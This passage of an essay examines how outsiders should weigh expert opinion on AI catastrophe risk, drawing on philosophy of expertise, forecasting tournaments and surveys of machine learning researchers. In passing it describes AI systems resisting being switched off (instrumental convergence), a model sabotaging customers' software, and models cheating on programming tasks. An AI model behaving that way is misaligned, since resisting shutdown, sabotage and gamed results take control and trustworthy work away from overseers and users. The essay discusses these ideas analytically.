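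Goldman also notes that success is more impressive when luck can't explain it. Engineers who land a spacecraft on the Moon have found one of the few sequences of steps that work among countless that don't. Someone who answers yes or no when asked whether AI will cause a catastrophe could easily be right by luck. Predictions about benchmark scores or how models misbehave are more useful because there are many of them and some can already be checked. The novice still has to decide how far success at those predictions is evidence of skill at predicting catastrophe.

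### When only an expert can recognise an expert

Goldman's approach assumes that outsiders can see some of an expert's results. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, considers subjects where they can't see any. A passenger can trust aeronautical engineers because planes rarely crash. She can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work, so she can trust particle physicists indirectly. A "cognitive island" is a subject with no test of success that outsiders can understand and no link to another subject that has one. Nguyen's likeliest examples are morality and aesthetics. He uses "cognitive swamp" for a subject that outsiders can check only with great difficulty, and suggests that high-end finance was something like this before the mortgage crash.

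Anyone can see whether a chatbot follows instructions, and some of the methods that make it do so came from safety research. But no working product yet depends on a theory of how to align a system more capable than its overseers, so outsiders have nothing like a plane crash or a working reactor by which to judge such theories.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that moral experts are useless to the people who need them, since only another expert could identify one. If he is right, the same should hold in any field where it takes expertise to recognise an expert. C. Thi Nguyen disagrees, because most people who seek advice already know something. A student may notice that her adviser keeps raising arguments she recognises as better than her own. But this helps only if her own judgment is already roughly right. If it isn't, she will pick advisers who share her mistakes, and their agreement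 will make her more confident in those mistakes. Nguyen calls this a "runaway echo chamber".

A newcomer's initial opinion can affect which experts she comes to trust. Suppose she is 90% confident that advanced AI is dangerous. She thinks that any expert is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. One expert tells her that AI is dangerous and another that it is safe. The two statements cancel out, so she is still 90% confident of danger. By the rules of probability, she should now be 60% confident that the expert who agrees with her is good, but only 21% confident that the other one is. She will therefore give more weight to the expert who agrees with her on the next question, such as whether some safety method works, and his answer will influence whom she trusts after that. A newcomer who started out 90% confident that AI is safe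 would drift the other way. At least one of them is getting further from the truth, even though neither has been lazy or dishonest.

Listening to everyone equally is unlikely to solve her problem. Nguyen describes computer models in which Bert Baumgaertner tested this policy. When the simulated people's confidence didn't match their accuracy, the policy spread whichever beliefs they held most stubbornly. It worked only when the two matched, and Kahneman and Klein found confidence to be an unreliable guide to accuracy.

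Experts on an island can't settle public disputes either. Two senators with opposite views of AI will rank the same witnesses differently, and each will think her ranking is fair. Nguyen borrows the philosopher Sarah McGrath's point that morality has no equivalent of an eye exam to show whose vision is faulty.

### Critics at both ends of the debate

People who disagree about almost everything else in AI agree that its experts have not proved themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* argues partly against epistemic modesty. He thinks people should ask whether anyone gains by correcting the experts' mistakes. He wouldn't try to outguess the price of a widely traded share, because anyone who spotted an error could profit from it. But he sided with outside critics who thought the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was too tight, because the officials who set it did not personally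 suffer for its failures. He thinks people can sometimes beat the experts, and advises them to test their judgment with bets and experiments. Estimates of AI catastrophe do badly by his standard, because nobody could collect on a correct bet on human extinction.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare AI developers to alchemists in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alchemists had bold theories and occasionally impressive results, but they did not understand chemistry well enough to know what would work. Developers similarly grow AI systems through training without understanding much of what happens inside them. Yudkowsky and Soares think plans for controlling superintelligence are still hopeful ideals rather than engineering. The comparison understates the measurement and repeated experiment that go into training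 a model, but it reasonably describes the lack of a theory of alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. But if nobody understands these systems well enough to control them, it is hard to see how anyone understands them well enough to be sure what they would do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details aren't. For example, we can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go.

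This is a good reason to expect the alchemists to fail, since an onlooker can doubt that they will make gold without knowing any chemistry. But the claim that failure would kill everyone depends on what a badly aligned superintelligence would want and be able to do, and predicting that takes either a tested theory or a strong record of related predictions. People disagree about whether Yudkowsky has such a record.

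Narayanan and Kapoor start from the same ignorance but worry about overreaction. They point out that insurers can price the risk of car accidents because they have data on millions of similar drivers, while nobody has data on anything similar to an AI takeover. Forecasters have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that without data or a theory, a probability is only a guess. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but the median expert still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

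Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good overall forecasting record can't show whose estimate of a rare event to trust. They consider two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. The forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a judge scores each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better.

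This exaggerates the difficulty. If both forecasters answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, or roughly 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. A tournament of that size is possible, but its questions would have to be about things like floods and bank failures, and skill at predicting those might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use these estimates to set policy, because a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good reason not to cite "10%" as if someone had measured it. But legislators can't avoid relying on some estimate, even if they never state it. Suppose a law causes 1 unit of harm and would prevent 100 units if the danger is real. Judged by expected harm alone, voting against it makes sense only if the chance of danger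 is below 1%. A legislator who rejects the law because nobody knows the probability is therefore acting as if it were below 1%.

Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, agrees that the experts are missing but draws a more cautious conclusion. He wrote around 2021 that no "field" of experts was devoted to the arrival of AI powerful enough to transform the world. The topic draws on computing, neuroscience, economics and history, and no job or degree covers them all. He thought that relying only on AI researchers would be like asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI researchers know part of the picture, but building a technology takes different skills from predicting its course. He compared this kind of forecasting to predicting who will win an election, which is different from studying how governments work. Some people have since begun to do it systematically, as in the 2022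 tournament, but we cannot yet tell from that tournament's forecasts for 2100 who is good at it.

Karnofsky still thought that people should act before a field existed. He wrote that if greenhouse gas emissions had started rising only recently and there were no climatologists yet, it would be a very bad idea to wait decades for them before cutting emissions. He and his colleagues commissioned reports on the main arguments and paid outside specialists to look for flaws. He also hoped that publishing the case would attract people who could refute it. He estimated a more than 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, and about a 50% chance by 2060. He asked readers to examine the argument rather than take his word for these numbers, but a reader who can't examine it still has to decide whether to trust him.

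### The person who thinks alone

Even if no expert has earned a newcomer's trust, she has reason to hesitate before relying on her own opinion. *Epistemic Trespassing*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, discusses people who are competent in one field and pass judgment in another where they are not. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for colds and cancer. Medical researchers tested the idea and did not find the benefits he claimed. Trespassers often can't see their mistakes because they lack the knowledge needed to notice them.

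Ballantyne points out that some questions are hybrids, which people can answer well only by combining evidence and skills from several fields. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is one of these questions. A machine learning researcher who gives odds of extinction is also making judgments about economics, security and politics, so he is trespassing to some extent on fields outside his expertise, as is everyone else who gives an opinion. This does not by itself justify rejecting his view, because he at least knows one of the relevant fields, while a newcomer who substitutes her own view may know none of them.

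The argument from feedback applies to the outsider too. She has never seen a superintelligence either, and she hasn't spent years watching how smaller systems fail. Tetlock's experts did no better than newspaper readers at long-term forecasting, which is a reason not to rank the experts higher but doesn't show that the readers were better. Yudkowsky's question about incentives doesn't favour the outsider either, since nobody will reward her for being right about extinction or correct her if she is wrong.

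She should therefore be much less sure of any estimate, including her own. Suppose she first puts the risk at about 1%, then reads more widely and can't choose between people who put it at 0.1%, 5% and 50%. If she weights them equally, her new estimate is 18%. If the most worried person she takes seriously says 10% instead of 50%, it is 5%. She has no evidence to settle exactly whom to include, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such a number is too fragile to justify an expensive law by itself. But neither estimate is close to zero, or to the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. She has good reason to support precautions that would be worthwhile if the risk were 5%, and she should be wary of any policy, including doing nothing, that makes sense only if the risk is above 50% or below 1%.

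## The case for deferring on some questions and not others

"Is AI dangerous?" is several questions, and insiders know much more about some of them than about others. The middle position is to defer to insiders on questions where they have seen the answers, or soon will, and to stay unsure about the rest. A senator might believe Hinton about how neural networks learn without accepting his estimate of the odds of extinction.

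### Six questions instead of one

Deference is easiest to justify on the question of how present systems behave. Staff of AI companies use models before release, read unpublished test results, and know which faults a late change in training removed, while outsiders see only the finished product. If staff report that a model cheats on programming tasks, outsiders can usually check the claim after release. A senator should normally believe such reports, but she has less reason to believe a general assurance that a model is safe, because it is harder to check.

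Company staff can forecast what AI systems will do within two years using inside knowledge of which models are in training, how much computing power the company has ordered, and how well small experiments have predicted the results of large ones. Others can also score those forecasts within two years. But the staff's inside knowledge covers only what the models will be able to do, and they have no special insight into how voters or employers will react.

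A harder question is whether present alignment methods will keep working as systems improve. Safety researchers know which methods failed on larger models, even when nobody wrote up the failure. But they learn more from seeing a method fail than from seeing it work, because a method that has worked on every model so far may still fail on the next. An outsider should therefore defer more readily to a researcher who reports that a method failed and explains how than to one who predicts that a method will keep working or that every method will fail.

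Researchers also disagree about what an adequate solution would look like, but they know many inadequate ones. For example, a safety researcher can tell a newcomer who thinks an off switch would be enough that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from using the switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The researcher has the advantage of already knowing this objection, but the newcomer hardly needs to defer because she can follow it herself.

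The probability of catastrophe depends on all of this as well as on economics and politics, so insiders have only part of the knowledge needed to estimate it. They have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable, because that is a value judgment.

### Deferring to plans instead of probabilities

Splitting a question into parts can go badly wrong when the answers are put back together. Richard Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, gives the example of someone thinking of applying to MIT. One view is that she will probably get in but regret going. Another is that she has almost no chance of getting in but would love it there. Suppose the first view gives her a 90% chance of getting in and a 10% chance of being happy if she goes, and the second reverses these numbers. Both imply a 9% chance that she will end up happy at MIT. But if she averages the two views on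 each question separately, she gets 50% for each, which implies a 25% chance, almost three times what either view implies.

Ngo, an AI safety researcher, uses "worldview" for any outlook that generates its own opinions, such as an ideology, a scientific paradigm or one person's way of seeing things. He thinks people who can't merge different worldviews into one coherent picture should combine the worldviews' advice instead of their probabilities. They would estimate how useful each worldview's advice is, work out which decisions matter most from each point of view, and then combine the advice into one strategy. He compares this to a parliament in which each worldview has a delegate, and the more trusted worldviews get more votes. Delegates give way on matters they care little about in return for influence over those they care about most.

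Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend on AI safety and trusts two advisers equally. The pessimist thinks there is an 80% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI, and that a large research programme on current models would have a 1% chance of preventing this. The optimist puts the danger at 2%, but he thinks the problem is easy enough that the programme would have a 50% chance of solving it. The programme would reduce the risk by 0.8 percentage points according to the pessimist and by 1 point according to the optimist. If the foundation averages their probabilities first, it gets a 41% chance of losing control and a 25.5% chance that the programme would prevent it, so the programme seems to reduce the risk by more than 10 points. The foundation might then spend all its money on a programme that neither adviser thinks would reduce the risk by more than 1 point.

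Under Ngo's proposal, the foundation would ask each adviser for a plan. The pessimist wants to develop ways to verify a treaty halting AI development, and the optimist wants to protect hospitals and power grids from hackers who use AI. The foundation gives each of them $50 million. Ngo points out that controlling half the money is usually worth more than half as much as controlling all of it, because each adviser can fund his best projects first. The advisers can also bargain. Suppose both think a system for reporting AI accidents would do 80% as much good per dollar as their own plans. If returns don't diminish, pooling the money to build it would be worth as much to each adviser as $80 million for his own plan, compared with the $50 million he would otherwise get.

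The foundation could avoid this mistake by averaging only the advisers' estimates of how much good each plan would do overall. Ngo accepts this, but he thinks people more often average the separate probabilities, and he doubts that the overall estimates are comparable. Suppose the pessimist expects his plan to save 400 million lives on average, because it slightly reduces the risk of extinction, while the optimist expects his to save 10,000. Even if the foundation were 99% sure that the optimist was right and the pessimist's plan was useless, the expected benefit of the pessimist's plan would still be about 400 times greater, so the adviser who makes the most extreme claims would control the whole budget.

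This may not be a mistake. Open Philanthropy, which deliberately divides its money among worldviews, acknowledges a case for putting everything behind its best guess if the aim is to do the most good on average. It prefers to divide the money when several worldviews are highly plausible and extra spending on any one of them would achieve less and less. Neither reason would justify giving half the budget to an adviser the foundation thought was almost certainly wrong.

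Many decisions can't be split between worldviews the way a budget can. Ngo admits that if one worldview recommends going left and another right, any choice will be very bad by the standards of at least one, but he thinks real choices usually allow a compromise. A senator can seek a compromise while a bill is being drafted, but she eventually has to vote yes or no. Advice is also harder to judge than predictions, because people never find out how most of the advice they ignored would have turned out. Ngo therefore expects people to rely mainly on predictions in practice. He would give more credit for predictions that were original and roughly right than for precise calibration.

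### Combining worldviews claim by claim

One reader objected on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, that Ngo's approach goes in the wrong direction. The reader thinks most worldviews are local, meaning that they include strong claims about a few things and little about the rest. Someone can therefore usually accept an economist's claims about prices and a biologist's claims about cells without any conflict. When two worldviews do conflict, the reader thinks people should look into why each has worked elsewhere and where it might stop working. The reader argues that taking advice from each worldview without examining how it works ignores that information.

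Ngo replied that broad worldviews clash even where their holders know few details. An environmentalist may know little about economics, and a free-market advocate may know little about ecology, but each is sure that the details will support their own worldview. Yudkowsky makes few firm predictions about the separate parts of the alignment problem, but he is confident that no combination of them yields a solution. Other researchers hold the incompatible view that some combination does.

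The reader answered that an honest person should then admit that one of the claims must be wrong and that she doesn't know which. Ngo agreed, but pointed out that people sometimes have to act before they know which. By the end, the two suspected that they mostly agreed.

Their methods suit different questions. A senator asking how present systems behave can combine insiders' claims one by one, because a company engineer and a safety researcher have usually seen different things. On the odds of catastrophe, insiders' worldviews directly contradict each other, and she may have to vote before anyone has worked out why. Someone with a year to spend on the disagreement should follow the reader's advice and study the reasons for it.

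### Well-calibrated people or original thinkers

A few weeks before Ngo published his proposal, he argued with Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, about whether people should defer to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else, and he had begun to write as though AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who was smart and had thought about the subject for a long time. As evidence, he listed earlier predictions by Yudkowsky that he considered dramatic and overconfident. He worried that newcomers who deferred to Yudkowsky would neglect other risks and become needlessly frightened.

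Ngo thought this was plainly wrong. He wrote that having original ideas in a new field is very different from forecasting the weather, and that anyone who has them will have a mixed record. People with cleaner records, he thought, had mostly avoided making big claims. He argued that scoring predictions rewards people who say little, as well as those who report all-things-considered views borrowed partly from others. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but he thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, so people should correct for the overconfidence and still give Yudkowsky's general outlook a lot of weight.

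Garfinkel answered that being an innovative thinker doesn't make someone's probabilities reliable. Most people in their community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or 99%.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave an example of why the number matters. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic is worth only one ten-thousandth as much as it would be without the risk from AI, because only one future in 10,000 has survivors to benefit. If the risk from AI is 50%, preventing the pandemic is worth half as much. A funder who adopted Yudkowsky's number might therefore stop paying for pandemic prevention. Ngo objected that the funder would be adopting only part of Yudkowsky's view, since Yudkowsky also seemed to think that money could do little about AI. Shah came to accept that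 dividing resources among worldviews was reasonable, but noted that the division still depends on whom one trusts, and cutting one thinker's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget.

Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't done enough to support his main claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. He also said he should have explained how he picked his examples, which were the first that came to mind, and that he would have qualified or dropped one of them. But he still thought that Yudkowsky's record showed a bias towards dramatic predictions. He wrote that the first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers have usually thought about their subject the longest, but they may be attached to their theories, and some were early only because they were too easily convinced.

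Both of them have a point, because people use experts for different purposes. Suppose a geologist names ten sites where she is 90% sure there is gold, and she is right about two. If other geologists find gold at one site in a hundred, a mining company should still dig where she suggests. But a bank lending against one of her sites should put the chance of gold at 20%, not 90%. Researchers looking for ideas are like the mining company, and a senator who needs a probability is more like the bank.

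### Why researchers should think for themselves

A senator wants the best estimate available today, and for her vote, it doesn't matter whether she worked it out herself. A safety researcher who defers to her colleagues may also end up with a more accurate belief, but then the senator learns nothing from the researcher's opinion that she hadn't already learned from the colleagues' opinions.

Dellsén builds a theory on this difference in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*. He asks why anyone should think a question through when someone at least as reliable has already answered it. He disputes the common reply that people can't understand a subject on someone else's word. He thinks a student can learn how the parts of a model of an epidemic fit together without judging whether her teacher is right. He also disputes the reply that independent thinkers disagree and that disagreement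 leads to the truth. His counterexample is a dispute in 19th-century Germany between the followers of Hermann von Helmholtz and Ewald Hering about how people see. It absorbed much of the field's effort until the 1920s, and neither side gave serious attention to compromise theories.

Dellsén argues that experts should think for themselves for other people's benefit. Around 97% of climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet. Their agreement is much stronger evidence than the agreement between Goldman's guru and his followers, because most of the scientists have examined evidence for themselves. Dellsén recommends independence only to experts whom others may consult, and he thinks laypeople should defer to the experts' consensus.

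Researchers can follow this advice without ignoring their colleagues, by reporting their independent impressions and using their all-things-considered views for their own decisions. Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* gives the example of a doctor asked for a second opinion. The doctor *accepts* her own diagnosis, meaning that she treats it as true when she speaks as an expert, even if she privately believes the first doctor is probably right.

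Dellsén also proves that agreement among experts is better evidence when they are more independent of each other. The proof assumes that two groups are equally likely to agree on a claim if it is true, and that each member of one group is as likely to accept the claim overall as her counterpart in the other. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and each group has a 60% chance of agreeing on it if it is. If it is false, the independent group has a 10% chance of agreeing on it, and the group whose members influence each other has a 30% chance. The claim is then 86% likely to be true if the independent group agrees on it, but only 67% likely if the other group does.

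In *Value of independence between experts*, Wright rejects this result and argues that statistical independence does not make a group reliable. Two people who each toss a coin to decide what to believe are independent, but their agreement is no evidence that they are right. Two excellent scientists will usually agree because both tend to find the truth, which makes their opinions statistically dependent. Dellsén's proof excludes this comparison because it assumes that the groups are equally likely to agree on the truth. The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. If both groups agree equally often on true claims and one agrees less often overall, it must agree less often on false ones. Independence helps when it stops experts from copying each other's mistakes, but they also have to be good at judging the evidence.

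Dellsén's theory offers little to a senator who has to vote now. He acknowledges that experts' opinions are of little use to laypeople when the experts substantially disagree, as they do about AI catastrophe. If safety researchers think for themselves today, any consensus they reach later will be more trustworthy, but the senator may have to decide before they reach one.

Researchers who follow each other too closely can also stop producing the evidence that would correct them. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* studies this with a computer simulation in which each scientist repeatedly chooses between a familiar treatment and a new one that may be slightly better or worse. She uses whichever she thinks is better, and learns from her own results and those of her contacts. If everyone sees everyone's results, a run of bad luck can lead them all to give up on the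 new treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would show it was better. If each scientist hears from only a few others, some are likely to keep trying it for longer, so the group is more often right but takes longer to settle.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor) shows that the benefit of less communication doesn't hold up when the model's settings change. One such setting is the size of each trial. Suppose the old treatment works half the time and the new one 51% of the time. In a trial with ten patients, the new treatment has about a 35% chance of curing fewer than half of them. With 10,000 patients, that chance is only about 2%, so bad luck would rarely mislead anyone. In a later overview, Zollman (2025) himself writes that there is no simple answer to whether more connections are good or bad. He had also found, in *Social structure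 and the effects of conformity* (2010), that conformity can make a group more reliable.

Research on aligning systems more capable than people is more like the small trial, because present experiments test the question only indirectly. Safety researchers can still share all their results with each other while making sure that some people keep working on unpopular approaches. Ngo thinks deference should play a much smaller part in how people choose their work than in how funders divide their money. A student entering the field could defer to experienced researchers about which experiments have failed, but she shouldn't choose a research topic just because most of them favour it.

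### Acting on a warning without believing it

A person can also act on a warning she thinks is probably false. Suppose one of a company's ten safety researchers says a new model will sabotage customers' software, and the other nine disagree. The manager thinks there is a 3% chance that the lone researcher is right, in which case the sabotage would cost $200 million. Delaying the release for more tests would cost $2 million and have a 50% chance of preventing the sabotage. On average, the delay would prevent $3 million in damage, which is more than it costs, so the manager should order it even though she is 97% sure the warning is false.

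More generally, a precaution is worth taking if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the warning is correct, *r* is the share of the harm that the precaution would prevent on average, *L* is the size of the harm and *C* is the cost of the precaution. The manager defers to the researcher only slightly in what she believes, since his warning may have raised her estimate from almost nothing to 3%. But she does what he recommends. If she received 33 such warnings, she would expect about one to be correct. Ignoring all of them would be the right guess 32 times out of 33, but it would cost her an average of $100 million in damage that she could have prevented by spending $66 million on delays.

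This reasoning can be abused, because anyone can justify almost any precaution by describing a large enough disaster. The manager needs a reason to think the chance is 3% and not one in a million. The researcher's knowledge of the model gives her that reason, but the word of a stranger who had never seen the model would not.

The reasoning also becomes much harder to apply when people warn of danger on both sides. One participant in the argument about Yudkowsky pointed out that every strategy in nuclear policy faces the objection that it might lead to war. Similarly, some people warn that the United States will lose control of AI if it doesn't halt development, while others warn that a halt would let a less careful country build it first. A senator who votes for a halt because the first group might be right is ignoring the possibility that the second group is. She can fund better tests of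 AI systems without deciding which group is right, since the tests would be useful in either case. But before she votes on a halt, she has to judge how likely each warning is to be true and how bad each outcome would be.

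## Which insiders, and how firm are their opinions on risk?

The senator has to find out whether insiders have a considered opinion about the danger before she gives it weight. Thousands of AI researchers will give a number when surveyed, but people can make one up on the spot for a question they have never thought about. If she adopted such a number, she would be deferring to a guess. A considered opinion should stay much the same when the question is reworded, and the person should still hold it after hearing the other side's arguments.

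### Machine learning researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. About 15% of those who received the invitation took part. Each person answered a random selection of the questions, and the wording of a question often varied from person to person.

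In answer to one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16%. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. It would therefore be misleading to tell the senator that machine learning researchers think the risk is 5%.

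About 68% of the researchers thought that AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly. But nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. So if a researcher tells the senator that he is optimistic about AI, she still doesn't know whether he has ruled out disaster.

A second version of the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Yet the median answer was higher, at 10%, and the mean was 19.4%, compared with 16.2% for the first version. With 1,321 people answering the first version and 661 the second, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the means less than one time in 100. The 2022 survey found the same two medians. Nobody saw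 both versions, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers rather than any individual's. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the danger easier to imagine.

In another question, people had to assume that AI would one day outperform humans at everything, and divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, they gave 9% to extremely bad outcomes (the example given was human extinction). That is little more than half the average for the direct question about extinction and disempowerment.

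These differences are small compared with the gap between Hinton and LeCun. Every version of the question produced a median of 5% or 10%, so the survey is decent evidence that the typical researcher who answered would reject both 0.01% and 50%. But it isn't precise enough to help a senator whose decision depends on whether the risk is 5% or 10%.

Wording affects researchers' predictions of dates much more. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, the dates should be similar. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this level for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations by 2116. In 2022 the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. In 2016 the date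 for tasks was 2061, and the date for occupations was again more than 60 years later.

Differences between the questions may justify part of the gap. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science, and only the question about occupations came after others about jobs such as truck driver and surgeon. But the format alone also had a large effect. People who named the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave dates about 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

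Untrained people can be far more sensitive to wording. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included the odds of some rare events as examples. AI researchers are used to working with numbers, which may protect them from errors that large.

Researchers seem surer about wanting more AI safety research than about any particular probability. About 70% thought that society should give this research a higher priority, and adding work on bias to the list of examples made no significant difference, though that was a much weaker test than asking about occupations instead of tasks.

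Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but the median estimates of extinction risk stayed the same. This stability is hard to interpret. Researchers may have seen something reassuring in the new systems that made up for the shorter time to prepare. Or many of them may say 5% to mean only that the danger is small but real, in which case their answers wouldn't change much with the evidence.

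### How many have met the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who worked in machine learning or had studied it at graduate level. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, and said how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety.

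The statement that drew the most agreement, at 77%, was that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. Those answers can be consistent, since a danger can deserve attention even if other people exaggerate it. But a senator who hears that 77% of experts are worried could easily mistake this for agreement about the size of the risk.

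Field found two clusters of beliefs and named them "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves. They generally wanted very capable AI sooner. People who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

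Many experts may still hold a mix of views from both camps, because Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 1 would mean that they always went together. Academics' average score for the statement that AI systems will be tools was 3.09, almost exactly neutral.

Many of the experts did not know about *instrumental convergence*, a central argument for the danger. This is the idea that systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost anything. The argument that an off switch isn't enough is a specific case of it. Only 21% of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it, which is too low.) But 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced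 systems, so some accept the conclusion without knowing the argument by name.

The insiders least familiar with alignment concepts were also the least concerned about AI risk. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity and concern were only weakly related overall. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation also doesn't show whether learning about the arguments makes people worried or worried people look for the arguments.

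In either case, the senator should give less weight to a machine learning researcher's lack of concern if the researcher has never encountered the argument he seems to reject. The researcher would probably be just as unconcerned if the argument were sound, so his opinion is little evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The senator should also be cautious about the views of the most concerned people in the survey, because they knew slightly less about machine learning.

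The survey's evidence is weakest for safety researchers. Their average score for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But most of these researchers came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. All nine of their average scores are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. The whole survey had a response rate of about 10%, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

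Field also tested whether reading an argument would change people's minds. Each person read one of four texts, chosen at random:

- an essay by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, on the difficulty of giving machines the right aims
- Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future
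- a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, which didn't mention extinction and served as the comparison.

People then rated the nine statements again. They were slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Field takes this as a sign that the two outlooks are robust. However, only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and they spent less than five minutes on it. An experiment that small could easily miss a modest effect, and even people with no settled opinion might not change their answers after a few pages.

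### What happens when people argue for weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, gave insiders much longer to think in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised their forecasts. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast. The AI experts' final forecast was a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, still about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

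The superforecasters' confidence depended partly on when they expected advanced AI to arrive. When the organisers asked them to assume that AI able to match people or transform the economy would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction. The two groups agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the threats.

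Not all the forecasts were carefully considered. One participant recalled people who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. The background material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and four of them were 5%, so anyone unsure what to answer could repeat a figure that already had support. All the forecasts predate ChatGPT, which came out a month after the tournament closed.

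In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, this time on AI alone. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes a structured debate between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median worried participant spent 31.

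The worried group and the sceptics were forecasting the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4.

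Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they stayed so far apart. They also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work. They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought AI systems were less likely to develop lethal goals, doubted that even an advanced system could easily kill everyone, and trusted society more to respond in time.

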